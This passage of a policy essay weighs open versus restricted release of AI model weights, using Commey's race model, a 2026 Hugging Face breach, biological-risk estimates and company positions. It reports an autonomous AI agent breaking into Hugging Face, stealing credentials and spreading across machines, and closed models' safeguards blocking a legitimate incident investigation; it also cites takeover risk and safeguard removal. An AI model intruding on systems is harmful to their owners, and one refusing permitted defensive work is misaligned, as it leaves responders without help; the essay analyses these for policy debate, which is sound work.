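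Commey assumes that μ is 2.5 a year, which means defenders take 4.8 months on average. A reasonable starting point for λ is AISI's finding that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months at cyber tasks. The midpoint, 5.5 months, gives a λ of 12/5.5, or about 2.18 a year.

With these values, defenders would win the race 53% of the time with no deadline, 48% with a six-month window, and only 9% with a two-week window like the one Z.ai allowed for GLM-5.3.

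Over two weeks, lack of time limits defenders far more than competition from attackers does. Even if no attacker ever found a substitute, defenders would finish only about 9% of the time. Over six months, attackers matter much more, since without them defenders would have a 71% chance of finishing.

The next table keeps the attackers' average at 5.5 months and changes how quickly defenders work.

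| Defenders' average time | Two-week window | Six-month window | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4% | 25% | 31% |
| 4.8 months | 9% | 48% | 53% |
| 1 month | 36% | 85% | 85% |

Extending secrecy beyond six months doesn't help much because attackers have often found a substitute by then. Speeding up defenders helps much more. Funding maintainers, or people to screen reports before they reach maintainers, could therefore do more good than several extra months of secrecy.

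Results from Project Glasswing suggest that a μ of 2.5 is optimistic for open-source software. By early September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fixed about 16% of the flaws reported to them. If μ were 2.5, defenders would have finished about 65% of the work in that time. The comparison somewhat understates defenders' speed because many reports arrived late in the period, but it also overstates it because users still had to install the fixes. Large companies that repair their own products may well be faster.

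The figure for attackers is just as uncertain. Commey warns that the lag between closed and open releases can differ from the time an attacker needs to find a substitute. An attacker could succeed sooner by getting past a closed model's safeguards, or could need longer because the new open model is too large to run. Some crimes also require much less capability than the best closed model has.

The formula probably makes short windows look better than they are. It assumes that defenders are as likely to finish on the first day as on any later day, but they need time to write and test a fix. It also leaves out fixes that don't work and the risk that a selected defender leaks the model.

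Commey recommends tying the end of the window to progress, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a preset date. This would stop a developer from publishing while most of the work is unfinished. But a developer that waits for slow maintainers may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't wait.

### Which policy does best

Commey compares the four policies by adding up the benefits of access over time, then subtracting the expected harm and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. The benefits include privacy, competition and freedom from dependence on one company. The penalty is higher for published weights.

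Commey assumes that capable attackers easily remove a model's safeguards, but that the safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders. Adding them is worthwhile if the misuse they prevent outweighs the defensive work they obstruct, so it may not be worthwhile if casual misuse is rare.

At Commey's baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does best, slightly ahead of safeguarded open weights. Controlled access is third, and minimally restricted weights are well behind. Commey cautions against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, partly because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

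Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including how quickly each side works and how much casual misuse a release causes. The table shows how often each policy was best.

| Policy | Share of combinations where it was best |
|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% |

These figures show how often each policy wins within the ranges Commey chose, not how likely it is to be right. The results depend heavily on those ranges, so someone who wanted a particular answer could largely get it by choosing them. Controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges, but in 32.3% with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

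Controlled access was best in 38.2% of the combinations with the most casual misuse, but in only 2.5% of those with the least. It did worse when capable attackers found substitutes quickly or when open access had large benefits. To justify its decision, a developer therefore needs evidence about casual attackers in particular, but nobody has good measurements of how many of them a published model enables.

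### The case for openness: Hugging Face's breach

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's processing machines, then collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal groups of machines over a weekend.

The company had to work out what tens of thousands of automated actions had done. It first sent the logs to leading closed models through their commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and exploits.

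Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Agents using the model took hours, instead of the usual days, to work out the order of events in the attack, identify the stolen credentials and separate the real damage from decoys.

The case is good evidence for open models because the benefit was specific and urgent. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's Clem Delangue as saying that "open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". A company under attack can't easily wait for a provider to review its account.

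However, Hugging Face needed a model to read malicious code and organise a lot of evidence, not to write new exploits for Chrome. GLM-5.2 was good enough for that, although it was months behind the best closed models and much worse than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits. The breach therefore supports publishing models as capable as GLM-5.2 more strongly than it supports publishing the best available model for writing exploits.

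Closed providers could also have solved this problem without anyone publishing weights. Commey suggests an emergency mode that gives verified responders an isolated workspace for a single incident, while the provider keeps secure logs for later review. This would help only if access were fast, and responders would still have to share sensitive evidence with the provider.

OpenAI's investigation in August identified the main driver of the attack as one of its own internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. The attacker's abilities therefore didn't come from an open model either, and the breach doesn't show that open weights enable such attacks or that publishing more weights would have prevented this one.

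David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded from the incident that American companies shouldn't restrict their models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. Hugging Face was more cautious and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

One breach can't show how common the problem is. To judge how much defenders lose when models stay closed, researchers would need to know how often providers block legitimate investigations and how long it takes to get an exception, but nobody has published either figure.

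### The case for restriction: biology

In mid-2025, an AI safety researcher estimated that publishing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause roughly 100,000 more deaths a year on average than keeping those models closed behind good safeguards. Most years would see no such disaster, and the average comes mainly from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic.

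The researcher started from COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, and thought that publishing such models would increase the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 deaths a year on average. Reaching 100,000 deaths a year would take an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of deadlier pandemics and copycat attacks. The estimate is therefore only a rough guide to the scale of the risk.

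Even so, the researcher estimated that the cost would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and that open access would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% to economic output to make up for it. That gain would have to come from publishing the weights instead of offering the same model as a closed service, so most of what people gain from AI doesn't count towards it. The researcher doubted that the gain was that large.

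The same researcher nonetheless thought publishing these models would probably be worthwhile. Their main worry was that much more powerful AI could take control from humans, which they considered about 30% likely. Open weights let independent researchers study how models work and how to control them, and they also make the public more aware of what AI can do. A small reduction in such a large risk could outweigh many deaths from biological attacks. The researcher wasn't confident enough in this reasoning to campaign for release.

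A critic replied that safety researchers hardly use the largest open models and mostly work with much smaller ones. If this is right, developers could publish the small models and keep the most dangerous ones closed without losing much safety research. Giving outside researchers better access to closed models would further weaken the research argument for open release. If the benefit to safety research is left out, the researcher's own figures support restricting release.

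The weakest part of the estimate is the number of people who would try. Terrorists have rarely chosen the methods that would kill the most people, so a model could make an attack easier without anyone attempting it. But one widely reported attack could inspire others. The estimate also applies only to models that help amateurs a great deal, and the 2025 randomised trial found no clear benefit from the models of that time.

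The stronger argument is that biological defence is slow. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that capable models could let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while preparing a defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines.

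If defenders need three years on average (μ = 0.33) and attackers find a substitute after 5.5 months, as in hacking, then by the window formula defenders would finish first only 13% of the time, even with no deadline. A few months' early access to the model would help them very little.

The result changes if attackers can't easily find a substitute. If finding one took ten years on average, defenders would win 77% of the time. But one company can't create that delay by withholding its model, because other companies can publish similar ones. All the leading developers, including those in China, would have to withhold their models.

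If that isn't possible, governments need to prepare before dangerous models arrive. The researcher who made the estimate thought release might be worthwhile overall, but still recommended better screening of DNA orders and keeping virology out of the training data.

### What the main positions depend on

People who disagree about open weights often expect different things to happen after a release. The table lists four positions and, for each, a question whose answer could change it.

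| Position | What should happen | Question it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, must pass safety tests | Can tests before release show whether a model will help attackers more than defenders? |
| SaferAI | Developers shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities | Do attackers put new models to use faster than ordinary organisations can protect themselves? |
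| Hugging Face | Defenders everywhere should have capable open models | Does wider access lead to more working defences? |
| Tiered release (Özcan and colleagues) | Developers should open models only as far as they can show it is safe | Can restricted access last when other developers publish similar models? |

Anthropic doesn't support a ban on open weights. It calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and says banning American businesses from using Chinese open models wouldn't stop attackers. It wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with an exemption for less capable models such as those from start-ups and universities. It also wants tighter controls on chips and distillation.

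Dozens of companies, including Google and OpenAI, signed July's industry letter in defence of open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that didn't sign. Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but not with its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants to decide by testing.

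Tests can only partly establish whether releasing a model does more harm than good. They can show that a model writes exploits, but not how soon attackers would have found a substitute or whether maintainers can fix the flaws in time. Commey similarly argues that two equally capable models may call for different decisions. A useful test would therefore need to cover attackers and maintainers as well as the model.

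Critics also suspect the motives of companies that sell access to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Sacks and others see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect large companies from competition. This worry is reasonable for any rule that makes publishing a model expensive. It is weaker for tests that closed models must also pass, although Anthropic can afford them more easily than a small developer can.

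Henry Papadatos of SaferAI takes a firmer position, saying in The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders. The quick attacks on the OpenEMR decoys support this. But most of the autumn's attacks used old weaknesses that weaker models could already find. Withholding the next model wouldn't protect organisations that are still vulnerable to the current ones.

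Delangue agrees that attackers are moving quickly but reaches the opposite conclusion. In the interview with Forlini, Delangue argues that attackers already use agents and ignore safeguards, so defenders need the same capabilities, and that open models are the fastest way to give everyone those capabilities.

Hugging Face turned access into protection within hours, but it has experts and powerful computers. Open-source projects mainly lack people to check reports and write fixes. Wider access will help if more defenders use open models to send maintainers tested fixes, but it could make the backlog worse if they mainly send more unchecked reports. Researchers could measure the benefit by counting how many working fixes come from people who gained access through an open release.

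Advocates of tiered release want different rules for different models. Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open. If a model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, vetted researchers could download it, and others could run experiments on it in a controlled sandbox without getting the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

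This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer. Özcan and colleagues suggest safety cases, in which a developer makes a precise claim about a model's safety and supports it with evidence and reasoning. They want AI safety institutes to develop shared thresholds and tests. At present, one company can decide a model is too dangerous to publish while another freely publishes a similar one.

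Tiered release fits Commey's results fairly well, because the best policy in those results depends on how much casual misuse there is and how fast attackers and defenders move. Tiered release works best when a model is clearly ahead of anything people can download, since attackers then have few substitutes. Once another developer publishes an equally capable model, skilled attackers can use that instead, while the restrictions still shut out defenders who don't qualify for access.
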